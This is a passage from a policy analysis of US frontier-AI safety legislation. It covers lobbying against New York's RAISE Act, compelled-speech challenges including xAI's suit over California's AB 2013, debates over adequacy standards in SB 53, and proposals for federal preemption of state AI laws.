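Large companies did not unite in support of these bills. Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that AI companies opposed even SB 53 because they saw it as a step towards more onerous rules. In New York, much of the visible spending came from the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

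Transformer found that the network had spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in the state in 2025. The network had contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms, according to state records. One firm planned to recruit people to "champion responsible AI" and organise online petitions and community outreach. The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against RAISE and other New York bills. Almost $60,000 of that went on Google ads about RAISE, which appeared more than 6 million times. Some of the network's Facebook ads gave readers a form letter to send to Governor Hochul, and some of its ads on X warned that overregulation could destroy thousands of technology jobs.

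This was a modest sum by the standards of American lobbying, and within the range of what one large developer might have spent on RAISE paperwork in the first year. An investor would be unlikely to pay that much just to save one company the same amount. The penalties, the ban on risky releases and the prospect of stricter laws elsewhere are more plausible reasons for the spending.

Bores told Transformer that he had given the leading AI companies a draft a year earlier and a second one in December 2024. He said some replied in detail, but others, especially venture capital groups in California, declined to suggest changes and then paid for a campaign to kill the bill. He compared their methods to those of the tobacco and oil industries. Bores was defending his own legislation, and the network did not answer Transformer's questions.

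The network sounded milder about SB 53 once it was law. In *How California just got AI regulation all wrong*, which the network republished, Day (2025) accepted that the act "creates some AI transparency in California" but complained that states were regulating models one at a time without a federal framework.

This spending can explain why New Yorkers saw an argument 6 million times, but it is not evidence that the argument is wrong or that a researcher who makes a similar one was paid to believe it. The spending that Transformer traced went to lobbyists and advertisements, and its report does not connect any of it to Ball, Chilson, Rinehart or Thierer. Even a grant to an analyst's institute would be ambiguous evidence, because donors look for people who already agree with them. Stronger evidence would be an analyst dropping a long-held position soon after the grant, or letting a donor edit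 the work. Thierer seems to have been consistent, since his objections to SB 53 closely follow those he made to SB 1047 a year earlier. Ball had called for published safety plans before SB 53 existed. Funding may still affect which analysts can afford to write full time and which bills they choose to write about, but those effects are almost impossible to see from one article.

### When government may require a company to speak

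The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out three tests a court might apply to a law requiring a company to publish information.

Strict scrutiny is the normal test for a law that requires people to say something. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. Courts are more lenient about commercial speech, which includes advertising and, in many courts, information that helps people decide whether to buy something. Under the intermediate test, from *Central Hudson*, the law must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. The easiest test for the state to meet comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985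 case that allows government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and the duty is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass this test.

Much therefore depends on what counts as uncontroversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a city's rule requiring shops to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. But courts have struck down compulsory cancer warnings for glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the danger.

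Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 are closer to the AI laws. In one, the judges applied strict scrutiny and blocked a California requirement that social media companies report how they moderated categories of content chosen by the state, including hate speech and misinformation. They suggested, however, that a state could make companies publish their existing moderation policies. The other blocked a law that made online businesses report on the risks their products posed to children. The judges objected that businesses would have to "opine on" potential harm, which went beyond stating facts about a product.

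By this reasoning, some parts of SB 53 would be easier to defend in court than others. A model's release date and the languages it supports are plain facts. A safety framework describes the company's own policies, which is roughly what the judges in the social media case thought a state could demand. The public would learn the most about danger from the summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, but these are the hardest to defend because a company must give its opinion about a kind of harm that the legislature has defined. California could reply that each company chooses its own tests and danger thresholds, and that a biological attack is not a political controversy in the way that hate speech is. Under the cancer cases, though, a scientific dispute can be enough to make a disclosure controversial, and experts disagree about how much AI models help an attacker.

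Hedger (2025) used this argument against RAISE in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, five days after the Senate passed the bill. He was writing for NetChoice, a trade association that promotes free enterprise and free expression online and had brought the case about risks to children. He argued that making companies describe how they would "reduce the risk of critical harm" compelled speech in the same way. The decision does not bind federal courts in New York, which are in another circuit. The 2026 rewrite also weakened his objection. It dropped the adequacy standard for safety plans, which would have made a company take a public position on whether its safeguards were good enough, and now mainly requires the company to describe what it does.

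### xAI's lawsuit

The most important current case concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train their models. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation, and was too vague to obey.

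In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law during the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog that describes itself as "often libertarian", reproduced much of his ruling. Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between models. A hospital, for example, might want to know whether a model had trained on medical data. xAI argued that California really wanted to expose supposedly biased data in order to influence the views xAI's models expressed. Bernal answered that the remarks about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that the statute mentioned no such aim.

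The judge applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court had seldom used the *Zauderer* test outside cases about misleading advertising, though he was tempted to call the summaries factual and uncontroversial. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but he saw "a distinct possibility" that it would. With more evidence, xAI might prove that the law demanded more than it needed to, or that the summaries were of little use to consumers. A state cannot usually justify such a law by consumers' curiosity alone.

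xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, the court had not published a decision by 28 November. xAI wants the judges to apply strict scrutiny. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). In a brief supporting him, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and 28 scholars and organisations compared the summaries to the list of ingredients on a food label and asked for the *Zauderer* test. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief in favour of lenient review, which argues that people need this information as citizens as well as consumers.

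The court's reasoning will matter more to SB 53 than the result. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported that a broad ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, although campaigners on California's side thought the company would probably lose. If the judges apply strict scrutiny to a list of data sources, a summary of catastrophic risks is unlikely to receive a more lenient standard. SB 53 would remain vulnerable even if California won, because a court could accept that a list of data sources is like a list of ingredients and still regard a risk assessment as an opinion.

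If the court applies the *Central Hudson* test, the disagreement between Chilson and Ball could become a legal question. California would have to show that SB 53 directly advances a substantial interest. Preventing mass casualties is a stronger interest than satisfying curiosity, but the state would still need evidence that publishing safety plans helps prevent them, or that informing the public is a sufficient purpose in itself.

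xAI's argument about trade secrets is less of a threat to SB 53, which allows redactions. Sokhansanj pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published very general summaries under AB 2013, which makes it harder for xAI to show that the law would force it to reveal anything valuable. xAI itself does not resist every kind of disclosure. The brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework" that the company issued on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued.

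### An argument the analysts left alone

None of the market-liberal analysts who judged SB 53 appears to have used the compelled-speech argument against it. Hedger used it against RAISE, but he was speaking for a trade association. Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting ‘cumbersome’ state AI regulation* (2025) reported that President Trump's December 2025 executive order also took up the idea, telling officials to identify state laws that may force AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A new Justice Department task force would then challenge laws that officials considered too burdensome.

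The argument would be awkward for several of these analysts because the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states. Ball's federal bill, which would require safety frameworks and model specifications, would have to pass the same tests as SB 53. The voluntary safe harbour that interested Thierer would be easier to defend because companies that objected to publishing could decline to take part.

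If successful compelled-speech challenges made disclosure laws too difficult to write, a legislature worried about catastrophe could also require safeguards directly, an approach that market-liberal analysts like even less. The compelled-speech objection applies most directly to laws that only require disclosure, because they make a company describe its precautions. A requirement to take reasonable precautions mainly regulates the company's conduct, though developers might argue that a model's output is itself protected speech.

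## Must a published safety plan be good enough?

A legal duty to take reasonable precautions avoids much of the compelled-speech problem, but somebody has to decide which precautions are reasonable. The RAISE Act as first passed would have imposed such a duty. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act leave the quality of a safety plan to the company that writes it.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule, and a driver can tell from the speedometer whether she is breaking it. A law against driving faster than is "reasonable and prudent" is a standard, and the driver has to guess what a police officer, and perhaps later a judge, will think of her speed in that weather and traffic. A rule is easier to obey and enforce, but the limit is the same on a dry road at noon as on an icy one at midnight. A standard can adjust to the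 conditions, but what it forbids depends partly on who applies it.

Laws on frontier AI mix rules and standards. The threshold of 10^26 operations is a rule, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is exempt however dangerous it is. RAISE as passed also set a standard when it banned releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Even SB 53 has some wording that is open to interpretation. In Out of Control, Chilson complained that phrases such as "loss of control" and "no meaningful human oversight" were vague enough for an employee facing dismissal to base a whistleblower claim on them. A court might then suspend the dismissal for months.

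Market-liberal analysts have several reasons to distrust standards. If a company cannot tell in advance whether a release is lawful, its lawyers may treat every doubtful case as forbidden, and the law will deter more than legislators intended. Standards also let officials treat similar companies differently. An attorney general running for governor could sue an unpopular developer and ignore a popular one, and the statute's wording would support both decisions. And legislators can take credit for banning unreasonable risks without specifying which risks those are.

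Yet some of the same analysts defend the common law, which relies on standards, especially "reasonable care". Ball praised the courts' handling of the Raine case, for example. The two positions are compatible because judges have applied reasonable care to cars, ladders and medicines in thousands of cases, so a lawyer can often predict the result. The person suing has usually been injured, and the court examines something that has already happened. Under RAISE as passed, an official could have sued before any harm occurred, over a technology with almost no precedents. There are perhaps ten companies at the American frontier, and defendants often prefer to settle, so courts might have needed many years to give "unreasonable risk" a predictable meaning.

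### The Reason Foundation's case against RAISE

The Reason Foundation based its argument on the bill's wording, which made the legality of a release depend on whether the risk was "unreasonable." The legislature did not define that word or offer examples, metrics or probability thresholds. State officials, especially the Attorney General, would therefore decide which risks justified action, and the bill did not guarantee the public a say as the meaning developed. The foundation concluded that lawmakers had handed the executive a decision they should have made themselves.

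As the foundation said, the text published by the New York State Senate never defines "unreasonable risk," a phrase it uses three times. It does define critical harm, by the number of casualties, the amount of damage and the kind of event, so the Attorney General could not have used the ban against a model that gave biased advice on loans, for instance. But the text left open how likely a critical harm had to be and how much precaution was enough.

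The legislature could have narrowed those questions. SB 1047's final text listed factors a court could consider, including how a developer's safety protocol compared with its competitors'. RAISE as passed had no such list, although it required developers to consider industry best practices when they reviewed their protocols each year. People who did not oppose regulation also made the complaint. The foundation quoted Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had called some of the key definitions "overly broad/unclear".

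The foundation's commentary weakens its own case by giving the casualty threshold as 100 million people instead of 100. At that threshold, an engineered disease that killed a million people would have counted only because of the financial damage. Under the correct figure, the Attorney General could act on many more plausible events.

The independent reviews and fines that the foundation described come from the New York State Senate's original text of March 2025, which required a yearly outside audit with a published report. It set fines of up to 5 per cent of a developer's total computing costs for a first violation and 15 per cent for later ones, or $5 million and $15 million for a developer that had spent $100 million. An intermediate version kept the audit but replaced the percentages with maximums of $10 million and $30 million. In the bill that passed, each developer reviewed its own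 protocol once a year. Removing the audits made the bill cheaper to obey but its standard harder to interpret, because the published reports would have given companies and courts some record of good practice.

The argument's weakest step is its conclusion that, because the term was undefined, the Attorney General would decide what was safe. The Attorney General could only have brought a civil case, and a judge would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable. The commentary mentions public comment on agency rules, but the bill as passed gave no agency the power to write any. Still, the power to choose whom to sue would have given the Attorney General influence, because a company facing a $10 million penalty and a possible court order against its main product might have accepted the Attorney General's view rather than contest it in court.

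A numerical definition would not have solved the problem. Suppose the legislature had banned any release that carried a yearly chance of critical harm above 1 in 10,000. Nobody has a way to measure that chance, so one expert might estimate it at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million, and a judge would have to choose between them.

Negligence law has a well-known formula for this choice, which the federal judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a set of safety tests costs $2 million, and the possible loss is $1 billion. If running the tests and acting on the results would cut the chance of that loss by half a percentage point, they are worth $5 million, and skipping them is unreasonable. If they would cut it by only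 a tenth of a point, they are worth $1 million, and a company may reasonably skip them. "Unreasonable" therefore has a fairly definite structure, but applying it requires an estimate of probability, which is what experts disagree about most and which better drafting could not have supplied.

### Freedom to choose, and freedom to do nothing

Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported RAISE as passed but thought it insufficient on its own, saw its open wording as an advantage for companies. The bill required them to reduce risk appropriately and describe their tests, but let them choose which tests and protections to use. He expected the costs to be small even if the state enforced the law as aggressively and perversely as it could. He offered little argument for the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, because he thought it obvious that nobody should release one.

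His point about flexibility is strongest against a law that specifies the tests. If New York had required a fixed list of written questions about pathogens in June 2025, developers would still have to ask them after researchers had found better methods. The Reason Foundation also dislikes prescriptive rules and praised SB 53 for avoiding "rigid technical requirements". But if precise safety rules are too rigid and open standards are too vague, a legislature can do little except require disclosure. That position makes sense if nobody yet knows what good practice is. But the foundation's reasoning is then an argument against letting the state judge safety plans at all until more is known, so the undefined term was not the main problem.

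The way New York resolved the dispute suggests the same conclusion. Hochul had asked for more specificity, but Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that she proposed replacing the whole bill with California's text. The final rewrite removed the term "unreasonable risk" instead of defining it.

But Mowshowitz's argument does not fully answer the worry about discretion. A company may be free to choose its tests, but the Attorney General may still tell it after the release that it chose badly. The company benefits from that freedom only if it can trust officials to accept a range of sensible choices.

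Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules for AI, criticised SB 53 for giving companies too much freedom. In a paper opposing the law as a model for Congress, the group called it a "good first step for transparency" but warned that a company could comply by announcing that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company could also drop a serious promise by publishing a new policy. SB 53 would not require a company to reduce a substantial risk it discovered in a model already on sale, unless the company's own framework committed it to do so.

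The group preferred the reasonableness requirements in RAISE as passed. For a federal law, it also wanted agencies to be able to turn the industry's best practices into minimum standards through a formal process. Over time this would replace some of the vague wording with rules, and public comment could give citizens the say that the Reason Foundation found missing. But the agencies would have more power than New York's Attorney General would have had, since they could both write and enforce the requirements.

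### A company that runs no tests

Suppose a company with $1 billion in annual revenue spends $200 million on computing to train a model using more than 10^26 operations and sells it in California and New York. The company admits in its published plan that it runs no tests for dangerous capabilities because it considers the risks speculative. The plan covers every other required topic briefly and truthfully.

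Under SB 53, the prediction by Americans for Responsible Innovation is mostly right, but the Attorney General would have one good argument. The act, as reproduced by AGORA, defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document in which a company refuses to assess anything may not count as one. The company could reply that the act only requires it to say how it "approaches" each topic, and that refusal is an approach. It could also remove much of the doubt by adding an assessment that involves no testing, such as an annual review of published research. Gluck considers it an open question how much testing compliance requires.

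The company could get into more legal trouble for its excuse, "Our model cannot help anyone build a weapon," than for its admission, "We run no tests," which is true. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The excuse might be false, and a company that never checked would struggle to show that it had reasonable grounds for it. SB 53 therefore does contain a test of reasonableness, but the test applies to what a company tells the public about the danger, not to its precautions.

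Under RAISE as passed, the company would have broken the law however "unreasonable" was interpreted. Its protocol had to "describe in detail the testing procedure" for deciding whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, and the company has no such procedure. Mowshowitz joked that a developer could publish a plan much like this one and then face the consequences if the public noticed, the danger materialised or the Attorney General sued, but under the bill the plan itself would have been a violation.

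Now suppose the company adds a token test. It asks the model twenty questions about pathogens and releases the model regardless of the answers. Because the company now has a testing procedure, the Attorney General would have to argue that its protections were not reasonable or its safeguards not appropriate. A precise requirement to describe tests catches only a company that admits to having none, so stopping a company that pretends to test requires an open standard. But a judge applying that standard would have to decide whether twenty questions were enough, and if not, whether two hundred would be. The Reason Foundation did not want officials to make this kind of judgment.

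The release ban would have been harder to enforce, because failing to test a model does not make it dangerous. The Attorney General would have needed evidence about the model itself, probably from outsiders who tested it after release or from the results of similar models. A company that chose not to test its model might therefore have avoided the ban until someone else discovered what the model could do.

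The amended law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), leads to nearly the same result as SB 53. It uses California's definition of a framework but requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. Gluck thinks "handles" might suggest that slightly more action is expected than "approaches" does, though the difference may have no practical effect. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a company fails to publish a "compliant document", so a court could consider whether a refusal to test counts as a framework. If it does, the court cannot consider whether the framework is good enough. The new state office could require the company to publish more about its decision, but the act does not expressly let it order tests.

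Both acts include a legislative finding that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that such findings help show what legislators intended. A lawyer could therefore cite this one to support a strict reading of the word "framework", but a finding does not create a duty that the rest of the act leaves out.

Negligence law would apply only after someone was hurt. Suppose an attacker uses the model to develop a pathogen that kills 60 people. The victims' families could sue even if the company had complied with every disclosure law, because SB 53 and both versions of RAISE leave other legal remedies in place. The families could use the published plan to show that the company knew about the danger and chose not to test for it, and they could compare that choice with the tests competitors run.

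They would still have to prove that testing would have revealed the model's ability, that a reasonable company would have responded with safeguards, and that those safeguards would have stopped this attacker. The company could argue that it owed no duty to strangers, or that the attacker alone was responsible. Nobody can predict with much confidence how a court would rule, and even if they won, 60 people would already have died.

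| Law | Does the no-testing plan break it? | When the question reaches a court | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not, if the company assesses the risk in some other way | When the Attorney General sues, with or without harm | Penalty of up to $1 million |
| RAISE as passed | Yes, because the protocol describes no testing procedure | When the Attorney General sues, with or without harm | Penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation, and possibly a court order |
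| RAISE as amended | Probably not, though the Attorney General has a slightly better argument than in California | When the Attorney General sues, with or without harm | Penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Negligence law | Not by itself, but the plan is evidence of carelessness | When an injured person or a victim's family sues | Compensation |

The threat of such a lawsuit gives companies a reason to write a decent plan even where no statute requires one, but also a reason to write as little as possible. Chilson raised a related concern about SB 53's internal whistleblower channel. He expected its required board briefings to leave a paper trail for plaintiffs' lawyers, and he thought companies would respond by checking boxes to protect themselves instead of improving their safety practices.

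### Enough for now, or a minimum to build on

People who disagree about adequacy standards often describe the new laws in the same words. The Reason Foundation and Americans for Responsible Innovation both called SB 53 a first step. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Bores said the RAISE Act had "raised the floor" and prepared the way for more disclosure and legislation. But the Reason Foundation wanted to see what the disclosures revealed before legislators went further, while Americans for Responsible Innovation thought AI companies' own warnings already justified a duty to take reasonable precautions.

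If a company disclosed that it ran no tests, someone who thinks disclosure is enough for now could say the law had worked, because customers, journalists and legislators would know and could respond. Someone who wants a minimum standard would point out that the untested model was still on sale.

Stanford Law School's commentary on SB 53 expressed doubt that publicity would change companies' behaviour enough, noting that financial disclosure had not prevented the 2008 crash and nutrition labels had not ended obesity. These examples show that disclosure can fail, but not that an adequacy standard would have done better. Banks in 2008 also had supervisors and minimum capital requirements, which did not prevent the crash either. A more serious problem with relying on publicity is that the victims of an AI catastrophe may not be the developer's customers. A shopper reads a nutrition label to protect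 her own health, but a business has much less reason to give up an AI model it likes because the model might help an attacker hurt strangers. Pressure on the developer would have to come from insurers, investors worried about lawsuits, or legislators.

People who accept mandatory disclosure probably disagree mainly about the adequacy standard. Ball doubted that officials could design good safeguards. An adequacy standard would only require them to judge the safeguards that companies designed, but they might do that badly too. Some critics had other objections. Chilson thought the costs of SB 53 outweighed its benefits even without an adequacy standard, and Thierer objected to California making national policy.

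The disagreement may narrow over time. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described SB 53 as a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. If most companies end up running similar tests, a court could compare a developer's plan with its competitors' plans, and it would be easier to predict what the court would consider "reasonable". That would weaken the objection that nobody knows what the word means, but it would not persuade someone who thinks the state should have no say over a release until a model has hurt somebody.

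## State law or federal law

Thierer did not think California should write AI safety standards, so he would have objected to SB 53 even if its standard had been perfect. People debating these laws often merge the question of whether AI developers should have to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks with the question of which government may require it. An analyst can support mandatory disclosure and still oppose every state disclosure law.

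The second question depends on preemption. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. A federal rule can be a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which does not. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states set a higher minimum wage. A federal disclosure law that was only a floor would give AI companies another set of forms to file without replacing any existing ones. Market-liberal analysts who want a federal law therefore nearly always want a ceiling.

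### Thierer's case against state rules

In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025) asked a House subcommittee to expressly preempt state rules on frontier models. He argued that the costs of such rules spread across the country and outweigh any local benefit. He also said state officials lack technical expertise and cannot see the classified intelligence that federal officials can use to judge threats.

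The first argument is strong against a release ban. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. If New York had used the RAISE Act as passed to block a model's release, the developer might have delayed it nationwide, and Texans would have waited because of legislators they could not vote out. The argument is weaker against disclosure rules, because their benefits reach other states as easily as their burdens do. Anyone in Texas can read a safety framework that a company publishes to satisfy California.

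The argument about expertise also depends on what the state is trying to do. Officials who judge whether a model's safeguards are adequate may need to know what terrorists are attempting, some of which is secret, but they don't need that knowledge to check whether a company has published its plan. Officials do still need expertise to understand the reports that California and New York receive in confidence.

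Thierer anticipated the reply that states should serve as laboratories, where one tries a policy and the others learn from the result. He answered that this fails when one or two large states set the rule for every company in the country. He cited a 1997 Cato Journal article in which the legal scholar Dan Burk made the same point about the internet, arguing that no state can experiment with a looser standard if everyone must meet the strictest state's. Montana, for instance, has passed a "right to compute" law that protects people's access to computing, but a frontier developer that moved there would still have to obey SB 53 if it did business in California.

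Instead of state rules, he wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to oversee the safety of frontier models. Congress could choose to give it more money and authority. States would keep their general laws, such as those against fraud and discrimination, and could apply them to harmful uses of AI. He suggested that Congress could divide federal and state powers by distinguishing between developing a model and using it.

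Thierer also told the subcommittee that Congress could consider new "light-touch" rules, which "could include new transparency requirements or tailored liability rules". He was more open to a federal disclosure requirement here than in his article with Frazier a few weeks earlier. But he did not recommend one or make preemption depend on it, so Congress could have followed his advice by preempting SB 53 and leaving transparency rules for later.

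### From preemption alone to an exchange

Ball's position on that last point changed between 2024 and 2025. While California was still considering SB 1047, he drafted a federal preemption bill with the lawyer Van Lindberg and Brian Chau, a writer who campaigned against AI regulation. Chau announced the draft in his newsletter, From the New World, arguing that stopping SB 1047 was not enough and that Congress should make such state laws illegal.

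The draft targeted state laws that its authors considered de facto bans on open research and publishing. One of its proposed findings was that the expertise to regulate national security concerns lies with the federal government. Thierer made a similar argument to Congress a year later. The draft left states free to legislate on misuse, including fraud, deepfakes and AI in medicine. Chau gave a political reason for leaving those areas to the states, saying that established industries liked their existing rules and would fight any attempt to preempt them.

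The draft would also have created a rebuttable presumption that a model's user, not its developer, is responsible for misuse. If someone used a model to write software that shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue that person, who could try to show that a failure of the model caused the harm. If they succeeded, the developer might share or take over the responsibility. This suits ordinary misuse but works badly for a catastrophe, because an attacker who is dead, abroad or unidentified may never appear in court to argue that the model was at fault.

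Chau's account of the draft mentions no disclosure duty for developers. By October 2025, in the *Be It Enacted* post on Hyperdimensional, Ball was proposing that federal law require developers to publish safety frameworks and model specifications. In exchange, during a three-year "learning period", states could not enact laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health or disclosure. The federal disclosure duties would stay in force after the limit on states automatically expired.

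Under Ball's proposal, states could still apply the common law and their general statutes on consumer protection, civil rights, privacy and intellectual property. They could also regulate how therapists or schools within their borders use AI, and refuse to buy AI systems for their own agencies. Ball wanted to stop them from making a developer change its product just to serve customers in one state.

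Read literally, the proposal would have blocked the kind of frontier law Ball minded least and might have allowed the kind he had spent 2024 opposing, such as SB 1047. As he summarised it, the proposal barred new laws, so SB 53, which Newsom had already signed, would apparently have survived. The RAISE Act, which Hochul had not yet signed, would have fallen under the ban on disclosure mandates. But a state law that simply required reasonable care, or prohibited dangerous releases, does not obviously belong to any of his four areas. Ball presumably did not intend this, given his remark about developers having to change their systems, and he admitted that his scoping was imperfect.

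Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, had pointed out that preemption works best where people agree on the right regulatory framework. Ball also accepted that no such agreement existed for AI. He replied that the technology was too new for much legislation of any kind, and that a mass of state laws would hold it back even if they never contradicted one another. That argument supports a pause in legislation, but it does not show that a federal disclosure rule would be better than California's.

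### Three replies on behalf of the states

Federalism is itself a libertarian value. People who distrust government usually want power divided, so that a bad law affects only one state and its residents can move to another. They can't escape a national law that way. Burk's point weakens this argument for leaving regulation to the states, because a developer that leaves California must still follow its law unless it also gives up its customers there. But the argument keeps some force, since a mistake by Congress binds everyone and can last for decades. Thierer's constitutional argument also has limits. He noted that courts may strike down a state law whose burden on interstate commerce substantially outweighs its local benefits, but in 2023 the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere.

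In his veto message, Newsom had given a more practical reply, which was that Congress had not acted. While no federal law exists, opposing state laws has the same effect as opposing disclosure, even for someone who thinks disclosure is worthwhile but would prefer a federal law. Unlike a moratorium with nothing in return, Ball's exchange deals with this problem, because the state power would lapse on the day the federal duty began.

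The last reply is that the feared patchwork of state laws did not appear, at least for frontier disclosure. A week before Thierer testified, Hochul complained that it was hard when states had different rules, and he quoted her in support of preemption. Three months later she signed the RAISE Act on condition that the legislature rewrite it to resemble California's law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) calls the transparency provisions of SB 53, RAISE and a newer Illinois law substantially identical.

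The number of state laws matters much less than how much they differ. If all fifty states copied SB 53, a company could send the same incident report to all fifty. At four hours a filing and $150 an hour, that would cost $30,000, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. A company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident also meets California's 15-day one. But if five states each required a different outside audit, the company would have to pay for all five.

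Thierer could answer that this proves his point, since New York has then set the deadline for the whole country. Illinois is a better example for him. The states have converged on what companies must publish, but Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act also requires independent audits, which California had removed from SB 53, so a national developer may have to hire an auditor because of one state.

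### Attempts to stop the states

Congress came closest to a moratorium in the summer of 2025. The House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws specific to AI for ten years. Bullock said the bill offered "essentially nothing" in their place. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a shorter moratorium, which Thierer defended in an article on 30 June. Blackburn then withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

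That result exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. The vote shows that this version could not pass, but it does not show that 99 senators would reject preemption in return for federal disclosure rules, which nobody had offered them. Preemption without a replacement failed again later that year, when its supporters could not keep it in the annual defence bill (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

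President Trump then signed the December 2025 executive order. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reported that the order directed federal agencies to sue states whose AI laws were "onerous" and to limit those states' access to some federal money, including broadband funds. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. Congress had passed no statute on frontier models that SB 53 could conflict with.

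The order should have troubled some free-market analysts. The Reason Foundation had attacked the RAISE Act for letting an official decide which risks were "unreasonable". The order gives federal officials similar freedom to decide which state laws are "onerous", and they can put financial pressure on a state before any court has ruled.

In February 2026 the White House told leaders of the Utah Senate that it opposed H.B. 286 outright and did not think amendments could fix it. The bill, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and would have protected employees who raised concerns. Utah is neither large nor Democratic, and the bill was mild and mainly about disclosure, so the objection fits better with a belief that states should stay out of the subject altogether than with concern about California's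 dominance or heavy regulation.

The White House expressed this belief in the legislative framework it released in March. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the administration argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumers and children, their zoning powers, and control of their own use of AI. Thierer had proposed much the same division of authority in September.

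### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for comment before any bill was introduced. Obernolte had supported the moratorium. The draft combined strong federal duties with preemption of state law. It therefore separated the question of whether to regulate AI from the question of whether states or the federal government should do it, which earlier proposals had not.

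According to Bullock, some of the draft's disclosure provisions came almost word for word from SB 53. Frontier developers would publish safety frameworks, release a model card (a document on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests) with each model, and report critical safety incidents. But the draft went well beyond California's law. The Commerce Department could set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of the documents. CAISI would become a separate agency with $100 million a year. It would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private auditors that would regularly assess whether a company's efforts to reduce risk were adequate.

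In return, for three years states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". General laws would still apply, as would some rules on what happens after a model's release. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the clause could displace all three states' frontier laws.

| Proposal | State laws displaced | For how long | Federal duties in return |
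|---|---|---|---|
| Draft by Chau, Ball and Lindberg, 2024 | Laws like SB 1047 that restrict open research and publishing | Chau's post gives no limit | None that Chau mentions |
| House moratorium, 2025 | Most laws specific to AI | Ten years | None |
| Ball's proposal, October 2025 | New laws aimed at developers on pricing, discrimination, mental health or disclosure | Three years | Safety frameworks and model specifications |
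| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" AI development | Three years | Safety frameworks, model cards, incident reports and audits |

Bullock, who describes himself as "an AI safety guy", thought the draft contained the best federal framework for frontier AI yet published. He partly shared Thierer's view of the states. He called Illinois's audit provisions well designed but found their requirements vague, and he doubted that the state could run a complicated audit programme for technology companies based elsewhere. Under those provisions, companies will pay their own auditors, who may compete to be the least troublesome unless someone licenses and supervises them. A federal agency could write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke an auditor's licence.

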